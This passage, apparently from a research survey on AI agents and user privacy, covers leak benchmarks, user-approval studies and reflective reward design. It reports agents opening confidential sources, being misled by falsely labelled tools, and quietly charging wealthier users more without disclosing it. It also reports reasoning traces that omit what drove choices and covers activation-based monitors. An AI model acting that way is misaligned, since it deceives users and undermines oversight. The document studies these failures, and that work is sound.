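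They also tested whether the labels only reminded agents about privacy. They kept the instruction but swapped two labels, so that asking the user was "extreme" and opening the private account was "minimal". Average use of confidential sources rose from 15% to 34%, slightly more than with no guidance, so the labels had worked as a ranking. Gemma, Qwen and Mistral mostly disregarded the false labels, but gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron each used confidential sources about nine percentage points more than with the instruction alone. A company could therefore mislead some agents by marking its own intrusive tool as "minimal".

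These figures depend on the researchers' judgment of which source was most intrusive, so they don't measure how often the agents went against a real user's preferences. Someone who has connected a travel account may prefer the agent to read it instead of interrupting them. The agents also could not know in advance that the sources would agree, so a booking record may have had a higher expected benefit than a public page because it looked more reliable. Mistral's figures need extra care because only 61% of its attempts were valid.

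A single rate per model also hides large differences between types of data. Without guidance, Nemotron opened confidential sources in 2% of runs that needed private communications and 73% of those that needed biometric or genetic data. Each type had only five tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an agent's behaviour with emails may not predict its behaviour with medical records.

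### Dearer flights for wealthier users

An agent can also use personal data against its user's stated wishes without disclosing it to anyone else, and a count of leaks would miss this. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Cisco, examined how agents use what they know about someone when they make recommendations to that person. Contextual integrity still applies, because an email about someone's taxes serves a different purpose from a search for a flight.

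The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, jobs, health, life events and neighbourhoods. The users made identical requests, and agents based on 13 models each recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. The agents could look up a user's profile or read their emails but didn't have to. The researchers subtracted the average price of the options recommended to the 16 poorer users from the average for the 16 wealthier ones.

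Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain where their results were reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect overall, with gaps of $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. For GPT-5.5, the gaps were $92 and $122.

These gaps don't prove that the agents acted against anyone's interests, because a wealthy user who asks only for "a flight" may well want a better seat, as Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge. A request for the cheapest flight is a better test. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash's flights averaged $336 for wealthier users and $128 for poorer ones. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, so asking for the cheapest flight removed most of the effect in those two models. A numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users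 who know their limit would therefore do better to give a number than to ask for something cheap.

The agents seldom mentioned any trade-off in their recommendations. When a wealthy user asked for the cheapest option, the agents usually did not disclose that a cheaper one existed or that the user's apparent wealth had influenced the choice. The researchers found this influence by blocking one type of data at a time. Without financial data, every model's flight gap fell to between −$11 and $17. Blocking only employment data raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171. When agents could read all the emails but not the profile, the flight gap was still about a third as large on average, because they could infer wealth from the inbox.

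The invented users were all either rich or poor, which may have made the effect larger than it would be among real users. Each test was a single request, so the results don't show whether an agent would adjust after a user complained about the price.

### Why written reasoning can mislead

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not fully explain the agent's trade-off. A model generates its reasoning one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that it mentions everything that affected the choice. For example, a user's wealth can make a model more likely to recommend business class even if its reasoning never mentions income. An explanation written afterwards is even weaker evidence of what caused the choice, since it can't have influenced it.

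*Privacy in Action* found that GPT-4o's reasoning before a leak rarely mentioned privacy, even though the prompt had asked for discretion. The model typically noted that all the information was relevant and then drafted the email. Shao and colleagues found that stronger models did write about privacy when instructed to protect it, but could still leak information afterwards.

Writing a judgment down can help an agent follow it, even if the text leaves out other influences on what the agent does. In the procedure that made models judge each flow before writing, Qwen3-14B leaked in 15.9% of tasks when it wrote its judgments down and in 30.6% when it did not. For GPT-4o, the figures were 8.3% and 11.4%.

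A user or researcher can test a stated reason by changing the facts it refers to. If an agent says it withheld a diagnosis because the recipient was a colleague, it should behave differently when the recipient is the user's doctor. If it still withholds the diagnosis, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The wealth study tested the opposite case. It changed a fact that the agents hardly ever mentioned, and their recommendations changed.

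### Reading judgments from activations

Researchers can also examine a model's activations instead of its words. Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *Privacy in Action*, did this with the probes described at the start. The four models whose activations separated the flows well still leaked information in 24% to 39% of 270 scenarios from ConfAIde, an older privacy benchmark. The researchers call this a "privacy awareness gap".

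However, the probe read activations at the end of a prompt that asked whether a practice was acceptable, while the leaks occurred when the model was answering someone in a conversation. The probe is therefore much like the question version of PrivacyLens. The probe shows that a model can register the distinction when a prompt asks for it, but not that the model does so while writing a message.

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. On ConfAIde, steering Llama-3.1-8B along only one of the directions for data type, recipient or condition of transmission raised its leak rate from 24% to between 53% and 63%, while steering it along all three lowered the rate to 2.6%. The directions clearly affect disclosure, but they don't work as independent privacy controls. The method was also unreliable across models, since a stronger push along all three directions raised Llama 2's leak rate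 from 24% to 43%. The size of the reduction in the paper's own role-play scenarios is uncertain too, because the paper gives the leak rate after steering as both 5% and 0.5%, and only the lower figure fits the 98.8% reduction it reports.

*NeuroFilter* (2026) proposes a filter that uses such probes to monitor an agent's activations over several turns of a conversation for signs of an inappropriate disclosure. Neither this paper nor the work by Wang and colleagues looks for a trade-off weight. To find one, researchers would have to read activations while the agent was drafting and vary the benefit and risk of the disclosure separately. They would then need to show that changing the quantity they found changes how much benefit the agent requires before it discloses something, including in settings they had not used to find it.

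### What an agent's choices can establish

Researchers can test an agent's behaviour without access to the model's activations. A single message containing a diagnosis refutes an agent's claim that it never discloses one. Researchers can also find out which facts a choice depends on by changing one fact at a time. If the test cases vary in benefit and risk, researchers can use the regression used for permission decisions to estimate how much weight the agent gives to risk relative to benefit, then check whether that weight predicts its choices in new cases.

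A weight that predicts an agent's behaviour well may still not correspond to anything inside the model, because an agent that underrates a risk can act the same as one that gives privacy little weight. Telling both agents about the risk should change the first one's behaviour more. Labels can provide this information, but the results can be hard to interpret. Gemma barely responded to the labels alone or the instruction alone, but responded strongly to the two together. It may have both underrated the risk and given privacy little weight, or it may have needed the instruction to know what the labels were for.

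Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If an agent passes n independent tests without a leak, the 95% upper limit on its true leak rate is about 3/n. After 3,300 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.09%. At that rate, an agent that sends 30 messages a day, or about 11,000 a year, would leak about ten times a year, even if the tests closely resembled its everyday work.

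## Whether users notice when an agent shares too much

Testing can't rule out rare leaks, so developers often leave the last check to the user. For example, OpenAI's Operator, a web browser agent, asked its user to confirm any significant action. If people stop the messages that reveal too much, an agent with poor judgment does little harm, and the messages they approve show what they are willing to disclose. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested whether people do stop such messages. Nearly half of their 300 participants accepted a draft that leaked private information, and about 60% of those participants later rated something in it as harmful to disclose.

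### Write first, compare, then rate the harm

The participants were US adults recruited through Prolific. Each read the emails, notes or calendar entries of an invented user and wrote the message the scenario called for. The researchers then introduced an AI agent, asked how much participants trusted it, and showed its draft beside the participant's own. Participants could prefer their own message, prefer the agent's, or say that both looked good, and they explained their choice. The researchers mentioned privacy only after this, when they listed the sensitive details in the agent's draft and asked participants to rate how harmful it would be to disclose each one, on a scale from 1 to 7.

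Only 46 of the 300 people brought up privacy when asked what worried them about the agent. They had not been asked about privacy earlier, and such a question would have told them what to look for. Each person also wrote their own version before seeing the agent's, which gave a baseline for what that person would disclose.

A disclosure counted as harmful only if the message contained the detail and that participant had rated it 5 or higher in the later ratings. This compares each message with its own sender's judgment instead of a general norm, and people's judgments differed widely.

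| Scenario | Model that wrote the draft | What it disclosed | Participants who rated each detail harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update for colleagues on Slack | GPT-3.5 | Money troubles | 50–66% |
| Facebook post about a trip | Llama 70B | Flight and hotel details | 74–88% |
| Message to a friend seeking a job | GPT-3.5 | Illness in a rival candidate's family | 66–80% |
| Therapist's Facebook post | GPT-4 | A patient's recovery | 32–50% |
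| Reply to the user's mother about work | Claude Sonnet | Confidential company strategy | 54–64% |
| Book editor's Facebook post | Zephyr | Plans for an unreleased book | 20–54% |

PrivacyLens, the source of the scenarios, classifies all 15 details as breaking a privacy norm, but on average only 57% of participants rated each one harmful. Half of those who played the therapist did not object to sharing on Facebook that a patient, identified as Michael, had been sober for 180 days. However, 64 participants also marked details outside this list as harmful.

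Zhang and colleagues chose these six scenarios because the agent had leaked every listed detail in each. The results therefore describe how people react to a draft that leaks and don't show how often they would encounter one.

### How the two bounds work

The agent's draft was the preferred message, or one of two good ones, for 48.0% of participants. To estimate what this would do to their privacy, the researchers calculated a rate for each person:

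harmful disclosure = (harmful details in the message) / (all listed details the person rated harmful)

If someone rated two of the trip details harmful and included one in their own post, their rate is 50%. The agent's draft contained every listed detail, so its rate for that person is 100%. People who rated nothing harmful get a rate of zero whichever message they choose.

The average rate for participants' own drafts was 15.7%. If people had sent the message they preferred, it would have risen to between 38.4% and 55.0%. The lower bound assumes that people who said both messages looked good would send their own, and the upper bound assumes they would send the agent's. If the person with the trip had liked both, they would count as 50% in the lower bound and 100% in the upper one.

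### Six patterns of behaviour

The researchers used a clustering algorithm to group participants by their choice, their harm ratings, their trust in the agent, how much they themselves had disclosed and whether they had mentioned privacy. The algorithm found six patterns, and four people fitted none of them. The table shows each group's median trust on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after the harm ratings.

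| People | Preferred message | Rated any detail harmful? | Typical reason | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 (28.3%) | Own | Yes | Privacy | 5 → 2 |
| 38 (12.7%) | Own | Yes | Own message sounded more personal | 5 → 3.5 |
| 22 (7.3%) | Own | No | Own message sounded more personal | 5 → 5 |
| 64 (21.3%) | Agent's (39) or both (25) | Yes | Agent's message was more useful or better written | 6 → 5 |
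| 58 (19.3%) | Agent's or both | No | Agent's message was more useful or better written | 6 → 6 |
| 29 (9.7%) | Mixed | Yes, but had disclosed the same details themselves | Seldom privacy | High, unchanged |

The 85 people in the first row did what developers hope users will do. One of them, replying to the friend who wanted a job, didn't want to use another candidate's misfortune to get ahead. The 60 people in the next two rows also kept the agent's draft from going out, but only five of them mentioned privacy. Most objected to the stilted writing. The models that wrote these drafts are now old. Newer models may leak less, but they also write better, so some of these people might now accept a draft that leaks private information.

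The patterns describe these answers, not fixed types of people. Changing the minimum group size produced anywhere from four to nine groups.

The group sizes also give reason to doubt the published bounds. If a person who disclosed everything they considered harmful counts as 1, an average of 15.7% over 300 people is a total of about 47. Almost all of any increase must come from the 64 people who accepted the agent's draft and rated something in it harmful. The 58 who rated nothing harmful score zero by definition, and the 29 in the last row had already disclosed everything they rated harmful. The average for the 64 rose from 9.6% to between 70.6% and 100%, which adds 39 to 58 to the total and would bring the overall average to between 29% and 35%.

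Counting the 58 as having disclosed something harmful gives an upper bound of 54%. That is close to the published 55.0%, so this way of counting may explain the discrepancy. Harmful disclosure roughly doubles even with the lower figures.

### Did people knowingly trade privacy for a better message?

Some of the 64 may have noticed the details and accepted them because the message was better. A harm rating covers only the risk, so a person can call a detail harmful and still want to send it. Participants did not choose again after rating the details, which would have been the simplest way to find out.

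The explanations give some evidence that users deliberately traded privacy for usefulness. In more than half of the 64 explanations, users praised the extra detail in the agent's message, and in some scenarios that detail was the sensitive part. The researchers also list an explicit trade-off between privacy and usefulness among the reasons, giving the example of people who put privacy first while writing but usefulness first once they saw the agent's draft.

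But most people who accepted the draft said nothing about privacy. After the 64 saw the harm ratings, the share of them who raised privacy concerns about the agent rose from 12.5% to 34.4%, and their median trust fell, which suggests they had learned something. Someone who had already weighed a disclosure and accepted it would have less reason to change their mind about the agent. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the survey had just drawn participants' attention to privacy, and a person can consider something without writing it down.

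In the replies they wrote themselves, the 64 people included very little that they later rated harmful, which suggests restraint. But the researchers had disabled copying from the scenario and pasting into the reply to stop people from using AI, so anyone who wanted to include a flight number had to retype it. Some may have left it out to save effort, like the woman who pasted only parts of her résumé into ChatGPT. Part of the increase in disclosure could therefore come from the agent including details that people were willing to share but didn't bother to type.

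Failing to notice is still the more likely explanation for most of the 64, though we can't say for how many. The 29 people who disclosed the same details themselves pose a separate problem, because no agent had influenced their drafts.

Participants also could not edit the agent's draft, although users ordinarily can. Someone who disliked only one sentence had to accept or reject the whole message.

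### When people name their secrets first

People who rate an agent's messages after a prompt about privacy may exaggerate how much they minded what it shared. *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by asking 450 US adults beforehand to name three real things they would not want their colleagues, or in another version their relatives, to know. An agent then wrote five messages for each participant in a simulated work meeting or a discussion of a family trip.

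The experiment varied what the agent knew. One version had the participant's whole profile, including the secrets, and another had the profile without the secrets. A third had no personal data at all. The experiment also varied who decided what to send:

- **Approval of every message:** participants could edit each message before it went out.
- **Approval when flagged:** the agent sent messages by itself unless a detector based on GPT-4o found something sensitive.
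- **No approval:** the agent sent everything.

Each of the nine combinations of agent and approval setting had 50 participants. Among participants who had to approve every message, those whose agent had access to their secrets reported more concern, less trust and less willingness to use it than those with either of the other agents. For the agent with access to secrets, requiring approval only for flagged messages instead of all messages lowered concern by 0.79 points on a seven-point scale and raised trust by 0.49. Willingness to use the agent also rose, but not significantly. Removing approval did not significantly change any of the three measures.

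The next table shows how many points higher or lower people rated the agent that kept the secrets than the one that revealed them. The figures come from the researchers' regression.

| | Concern | Trust | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every message | −1.39 | +0.88 | +1.10 |
| Approval when flagged | −0.66 | +0.16 | +0.05 |
| No approval | −1.52 | +0.95 | +1.15 |

When the agent asked only about flagged messages, people trusted it almost as much if it tried to reveal their secrets as if it didn't. The researchers present this as a benefit and attribute it to people feeling more in control. This trust may be reasonable, since participants could delete a flagged secret before anyone saw it. But if so, the trust score reflects both the agent and the user's chance to correct it, and is weak evidence about the agent's own choices.

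A high trust rating doesn't show that an agent shared what its user would have shared. When participants approved every message, they trusted the agent without any personal data about as much as the agent that knew them and kept their secrets (0.97 and 0.88 points more, respectively, than the one that revealed them). The agent without data could not have matched their choices about what to share, because it had nothing of theirs to share. Ratings of concern have the same weakness, since an agent that tells people nothing gives its user little to worry about. Willingness to use an agent also depends on how useful it seems. Measuring fidelity would have required comparing each message with what the participant would have disclosed, including the things they would have been happy to mention.

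Trust was at least slightly related to leaks. Among people whose agent revealed their secrets, those for whom the detector missed at least one leak trusted the agent 0.58 points less than the others. This doesn't prove that the missed leak caused the difference.

### How many people recognised their own secrets

In the experiment, all 150 people whose agent had access to their secrets saw at least one of them in its messages. Afterwards, 94 of them (63%) said that the messages had contained sensitive information. The other 56 did not, even though they had named those secrets shortly before and the chat had displayed reminders about most of the leaks. Some may have thought a secret was too minor to count, since one of the survey's examples was using ChatGPT to draft documents.

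| | Said messages contained sensitive information | Of these, removed some of it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every message | 31 of 50 | 30 |
| Approval when flagged | 34 of 50 | 28 |
| No approval | 29 of 50 | Not possible |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking users only when there is a risk helps them identify leaks. However, only three more people identified leaks this way than with approval of every message, a difference that could easily be chance, and slightly fewer removed anything. People who recognised a secret usually acted on it, so the main weakness of approval seems to be that people fail to recognise secrets.

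An agent that asks less often also depends on its detector. In the group that approved only flagged messages, the detector missed 24 messages containing a secret, so the agent sent them without asking. This affected 21 of the 50 people. When the researchers later ran GPT-5.5 on all the messages in the experiment, it missed seven leaks, compared with 61 for GPT-4o, but raised 106 false alarms, compared with three. Frequent false alarms could make people less careful about real ones, but the experiment had too few false alarms to test this.

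This detector also had an easier task than most, because the secrets were in the profile it searched. *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (2026) found that five language models' ratings of privacy and helpfulness agreed closely with one another, but each model's ratings correlated poorly with users' ratings.

Readers may also miss what a message reveals without stating it. *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026) surveyed 240 people on what personal information could be inferred from short texts, and they did only slightly better than chance. They knew they were looking for privacy risks, unlike a user checking whether an email sounds polite.

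### What an approval click can prove

An approval shows that the user authorised a message and had an opportunity to stop it. Whether it also shows that they would have disclosed the same things depends on how often they approve messages that they would object to if they noticed what was in them. Let p be the share of drafts with such a problem, h the chance that the user approves one of these, and g the chance that they approve a draft without a problem. The probability that an approved message has a problem is

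ph / (ph + (1 − p)g)

In the 300-person study, about 39% of those who rated a detail harmful had accepted the agent's draft. Suppose that a user approves 39% of drafts with a problem and 90% of those without one, and that one draft in five has a problem. Then about 10% of approved messages have a problem, half the rate among all drafts. That reduction is worthwhile, but approval is far from proof that a message is fine. If the user approves everything without reading it, approval provides no evidence either way.

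Approvals are more misleading when an agent learns from them. If a user overlooks a sensitive detail with probability m, and otherwise accepts it with probability s, the agent sees an approval rate of

m + (1 − m)s

In the 450-person experiment, 37% of participants did not report sensitive information. If m is set to that share, a user who would knowingly accept a disclosure only 10% of the time approves it about 43% of the time, and the agent would conclude that this user is close to indifferent. In the choice model used for permission decisions, with a benefit of 2, a risk of 1 and k = 1, the agent would estimate the user's trade-off weight at 2.3 when it is actually 4.2. It would then propose more disclosures of the same kind, and the user would overlook some of those too.

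Users also reject an agent's message for reasons other than privacy. In the 300-person study, 156 people preferred their own message to the agent's. Of these, 85 belonged to the group that cited privacy, and many of the others disliked the agent's tone. An agent that treated every rejection as a privacy decision would become too cautious about sharing information for people who only wanted a warmer email.

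A user who deletes the name of a clinic from an agent's draft and sends the rest has noticed the detail and decided against sharing it. Leaving the name in is weaker evidence of the user's choice, because they may not have noticed it. Edits can also show that the agent withheld too much, if the user adds something it left out, but a user who doesn't know what the agent found in their files may not realise that anything is missing.

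A developer could estimate how reliable a user's approvals are by occasionally putting a detail the user has asked to keep private into a draft, while blocking that detail from being sent. The user would have to agree to such checks in advance. If the user catches nine out of ten, their approvals are good evidence about details of that kind. For a user who catches only four, the agent should ask about the specific detail instead of showing the whole message with a send button.

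## Reflective dialogue as a way to learn a user's values

An agent can also ask its user to explain what they want before it drafts anything. Blair, Larson and Law (2024) introduced a system for this, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*. It shows people examples of an agent's behaviour, asks for their reasons and suggests considerations they may have missed. The same researchers published a revised account in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). They tested IRDA on respect and moral dilemmas, not privacy. It predicted people's judgments 9 to 12 percentage points better than a similar system without the reflective part. But people gave the test judgments after the conversation, so some of the gain may have come from the conversation changing their minds.

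### How the conversation works

In reinforcement learning, the reward function that scores an agent's behaviour often comes from many people's feedback, as in PrivacyAlign. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead used a language model as the reward function. The user described the behaviour they wanted or gave a few examples, and the model judged whether an agent's behaviour matched. In negotiation and other simple games, agents trained this way followed users' objectives better than agents whose reward functions came from supervised learning.

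IRDA replaces the user's one-off description with a conversation. In its main example, four agents each own an orchard on a small grid. One of them earns rewards for picking apples but not for collecting garbage, and the user decides how it should treat its neighbours. The conversation has four steps:

1. **Name the value.** The user types, for example, that the agent should act respectfully.
2. **Judge varied examples.** The software sorts more than 1,000 recorded episodes into clusters and shows the user the most typical episode from each. The user writes one to three sentences about whether the agent was respectful and why.
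3. **Reflect.** A language model guesses what the user's judgments depend on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests other considerations, such as whether the agent picks up garbage. The user responds, and can go back and explain the examples again if their view has changed.
4. **Judge uncertain examples.** The model reads the whole conversation in its prompt and classifies further episodes. The user explains the one it is least certain about, and this repeats until the model's uncertainty falls below a threshold.

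The model can then judge new episodes by itself, which makes it a reward function for one person.

Choosing which examples to ask about is called active learning. IRDA selects for variety in the second step and for uncertainty in the fourth. It measures uncertainty from the probabilities the model gives to the words "respectful" (p₁) and "disrespectful" (p₀):

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.90. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, U is 0.02, so the system has little reason to ask.

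In the absence example, this method should favour the question about naming the clinic over requests that nearly every user would grant. But it can't find cases where the model is confident and wrong. The varied examples partly protect against this, since the system picks them before the model has inferred anything about the user.

### Two tests of the system

Blair and colleagues recruited 21 people from the University of Waterloo for a study of respect in the orchards. Another nine took part in a study of self-driving cars, in which a car with failed brakes must either continue or swerve, and each option harms different people or animals. In both studies, participants talked with IRDA and then labelled 50 cases. To save time, they went through the reflective loop and the uncertainty loop only once.

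The researchers used 20 of each person's labels to test every method. They used the other 30 to train small neural networks for comparison, either on one person's labels or on everyone's. They also compared IRDA with an adaptation of Kwon and colleagues' method that used the same kind of examples and explanations but no reflection.

The car study reports ordinary accuracy, while the respect study reports balanced accuracy because one label was much more common than the other. Balanced accuracy averages the share of respectful episodes and the share of disrespectful episodes that a method labels correctly, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. The table shows 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the researchers report them.

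| Method | Respect | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% (53–65%) | 79% (74–84%) |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% (46–50%) | 77% (75–78%) |

IRDA outperformed the version without reflection by 9 points in the respect study (95% interval 5 to 13, p = .002) and by 12 points in the car study (4 to 27, p = .05). The second interval is wide because the car study had only nine participants, and its asymmetry suggests that one or two of them gained much more than the rest.

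Participants defined respect in very different ways. Blair and colleagues found 12 considerations in the conversations. One participant used only one, three used seven, and only one pair used the same set. Some participants' rules depended on the order of events, such as whether the agent collected garbage before apples. Matt Robb's rule that the agent check with him before agreeing to a pickup also depends on order, and a system that judged each message separately could miss it.

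The network trained on everyone's labels predicted respect no better than chance, which the researchers attribute to real differences in values. But participants agreed with each other more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.336), so the network also failed to learn what they had in common. A better model might have been more accurate with the same labels.

In the car study, where people agreed more (kappa = 0.460), both networks in the table scored at least 12 points higher than IRDA, though they are simpler methods. Networks given pictures of the dilemmas instead of lists of features scored 67% with one person's labels and 77% with everyone's.

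Even the other participants' majority answer might have beaten IRDA. With two options, chance agreement is at least 50%, so a kappa of 0.460 implies that two people agreed on at least

0.5 + 0.460 × 0.5 = 73%

of the dilemmas. The majority answer would probably have matched a typical person about that often or more, compared with 65% for IRDA. The researchers did not test it.

IRDA needed only four examples per person in the respect study and six in the car study, but it took more of their time than labelling did, and a user cares more about time than about the number of examples. The conversations averaged about 16 minutes in the respect study and 18 in the car study. At the speed people labelled the 50 cases, 30 labels would have taken about eight and seven minutes, though practice from the conversation may have made them label faster. It would also have been useful to test the language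 model with the 30 labels in its prompt and no conversation, since examples alone worked fairly well for permission decisions.

With only 20 test labels per person, the study can't show precisely how well IRDA learned any one person's values. The researchers also didn't train an agent with these reward functions, so the results apply only to judging behaviour.

### What changed between the two versions

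The 2025 version reports the same participants and the same main results, but it describes parts of the work differently.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the reflective loop | Preference clarification | Preference construction |
| Language model | GPT-4 Turbo, named for the reflection step | GPT-3.5, named for the system |
| Examples for the version without reflection | Chosen for variety | Chosen for variety and uncertainty |
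| Agreement about respect (kappa) | 0.336, but 0.23 in one passage | 0.336 |
| IRDA compared with networks in the car study | A caption claims that IRDA consistently does better | The claim is gone |

The difference in the examples matters more than the removed caption, which contradicted the paper's own results. According to the 2024 version, the comparison system received only what people had written before they reflected. If that is right, IRDA may also have benefited from an extra explained example, chosen because it was difficult for the model. The gain would then not be due to reflection alone.

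The new name for the loop reflects a change in theory. The 2024 version describes people's preferences as fuzzy and in need of clarification, while the 2025 version describes people as constructing preferences in unfamiliar situations.

### When the questions help create the answer

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarises the research behind this idea, including work by the psychologist Paul Slovic. People often have no complete ranking of options to report, so they build one from whatever seems relevant when someone asks. They may choose A over B but rate B higher, or decide differently when a 10% death rate is described as a 90% survival rate.

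This makes IRDA's results harder to interpret. Suppose the model suggests that picking up garbage is respectful, and a user who had never thought about garbage agrees. The user then labels the test episodes with garbage in mind. IRDA predicts these labels better than a system that has only the user's earlier answers, because the conversation contains the new rule. The improvement is real, but it comes from a preference the user formed during the conversation.

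In the respect study, seven of the 21 people went back to explain their examples again, and at least five said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate even when their views are fixed, because IRDA also did better in the car study, where only one of nine people went back. That is plausible, but going back was optional, so people could have changed their minds without doing it. The researchers could have separated better communication from changed views by having people label some cases before the conversation, or by adding a group that labelled cases without a conversation.

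One reply is that the user's preference after reflection is a better target for the agent anyway. An answer given without reflection is also constructed, perhaps from whichever example came first. If a suggestion reveals a consequence the user had overlooked, the revised answer is better informed, and an agent that followed the original answer would be acting on the user's oversight.

However, whoever writes the questions influences what the user considers. A user will tend to be more cautious if the agent asks who else might read a message than if it asks how the message could help. The user would have reflected in either case, and might endorse either result.

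Telling a model to stay neutral may not prevent this. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults write advice about other people's dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city. Three-quarters of them first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any values. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

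Compared with the readers, people who had talked with a model gave personal goals more priority over social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale based on six-point ratings. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. People's opinions of the AI did not predict how much their priorities moved, so a user's satisfaction with a conversation is a poor test of whether it influenced them. The study measured general values, not disclosure, but an agent that saved a preference right after such a conversation could be saving a temporary one.

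IRDA may also influence users through its guesses about them. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) discusses choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice and then defend an option they had rejected. Such switches have changed people's later preferences for faces and how they intended to vote. A user might accept a wrong guess about their reasons in the same way, and then start to follow it. Researchers could test this by sometimes offering a guess that contradicts the user's answers and counting how many people correct it.

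A preference that depends somewhat on the question can still guide an agent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts, and describes treating this as a weak preference for A as defensible. But if a leak is four times as bad as an omission, the threshold for disclosure is 80%, so the agent should ask a user who chooses disclosure in 75% of contexts.

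*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that developers should measure and govern how AI systems influence the way people form preferences, instead of only matching the preferences people already have. For IRDA, this would mean giving similar users different sets of questions and comparing their later choices. If the groups made similar choices, the questions probably had little influence on them.

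### What would carry over to disclosure

Much of IRDA's procedure would work with draft messages in place of orchard episodes, but its accuracy figures tell us almost nothing about disclosure.

| Part of IRDA | What carries over | What needs a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Varied examples | The user can judge drafts, which are already text | Whether the clusters differ in what the drafts disclose, and not just in topic |
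| Reflection | The model can suggest considerations such as who might forward a message | Whether its suggestions make people disclose more or less |
| Uncertain examples | The same formula works for "send" and "don't send" | Whether the model is confidently wrong about rare but harmful details |
| Personal reward function | The model can check a draft against the conversation before the agent sends it | Whether it matches the user for new recipients and types of data |

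The reward function would also need to change, because IRDA gives each case only a 1 or a 0. These scores can't rank two acceptable messages or show how much benefit would justify a risk. To learn how a user weighs benefit against risk, IRDA would have to ask about drafts that vary in both. A test should also report over-sharing and over-withholding separately, because balanced accuracy combines the two.

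Asking about concrete drafts is probably essential. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each about their lives and values. GPT-5 then predicted their answers to 25 everyday dilemmas. Its predictions were right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Predicting the other participants' majority answer was right 40.7% of the time.

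Su and colleagues had another model look for the cause of the errors on the multiple-choice questions. For 85% of the errors, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's answer over the alternatives. People had described their general character, which wasn't enough to tell what they would do. Su and colleagues recommend short questions that closely resemble the decisions an agent will face. IRDA's examples are of this kind, which may be why its much shorter conversation helped.

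An agent should also be careful about taking users at their word. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people talk with AI agents before choosing whether to cooperate with them in a game. Eight language models predicted the choices from people's earlier decisions, with or without the conversation. When people had said what they would do, adding the conversation barely changed overall accuracy, and it improved predictions when they kept their word but worsened them when they broke it. A test of disclosure should therefore include cases that tempt users to break a rule they have stated.

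### An illustration with a diagnosis

In this invented conversation, Maya, who has multiple sclerosis, tells her agent, "Be discreet about my health at work." The agent shows her three drafts about an absence. She accepts "I have a medical appointment" for the team chat. She rejects "I'm seeing my neurologist" for a colleague who is covering for her, because it reveals too much. She accepts an email to her manager that names the disease, since he already knows.

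The agent tells Maya that she seems to decide based on whether the recipient already knows the diagnosis, and asks whether it also matters that someone could forward the message. Maya hadn't thought of that. She answers, "He can know, but I don't want it in writing," and now rejects the email. The agent then shows her the draft it is least certain about, a written reply to an occupational health nurse who needs the diagnosis to arrange shorter shifts. Maya approves the reply because the nurse can't help without that information.

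To check what the agent has learned, a researcher would write down its predictions for new requests before Maya sees them.

| New request | Prediction | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager asks by email why she needs Friday off | Mention treatment but not the disease | Whether she keeps the rule she formed in the conversation |
| An insurer needs the diagnosis in writing to pay a claim | Name the disease | Whether need also outweighs the written record for a new recipient |
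| A client asks whether she is seriously ill | Don't name the disease | Little about Maya, since most people would probably choose the same |
| A coworker with the same disease privately asks for advice | Ask Maya | Whether the agent recognises a case her rules don't settle |

Maya would make her choices without seeing the agent's predictions. The researcher would compare her choices with those predictions, with the predictions of an agent that had only her yes-or-no answers to the drafts, and with what most other people chose. A real test would need dozens of requests for each user.

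Maya should also answer her manager's request before the conversation and again a few weeks later. If she objects to naming the disease only on the day of the conversation, the question about forwarding probably caused a passing worry. If she still objects weeks later, the agent has good reason to follow the rule, although she might never have adopted it if the agent had asked how the details could help her manager plan.

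## Privacy conversations between agent and user

In their position paper, Zhang and colleagues model each user as having a hidden reward function and propose that the agent learn it by talking with the user about specific uses of their data. They suggest that the two discuss from time to time whether the agent's internal trade-off is the one the user would make. They did not build the system, but other researchers have tested parts of it. An agent can learn a good deal about its user from a few well-chosen questions. But a conversation can also change what the user wants, so the user's answer is weak evidence that the agent's trade-off matches theirs unless the agent predicted the answer beforehand.

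### The loop and its formal terms

The proposal concerns an agent that makes recommendations in conversation. It works in four steps:

1. **Explain the choice.** The agent describes the context C by the five parameters of contextual integrity and lists what it could do. It tells the user which data each option needs, who would receive the data, how long they would keep it and what could go wrong.
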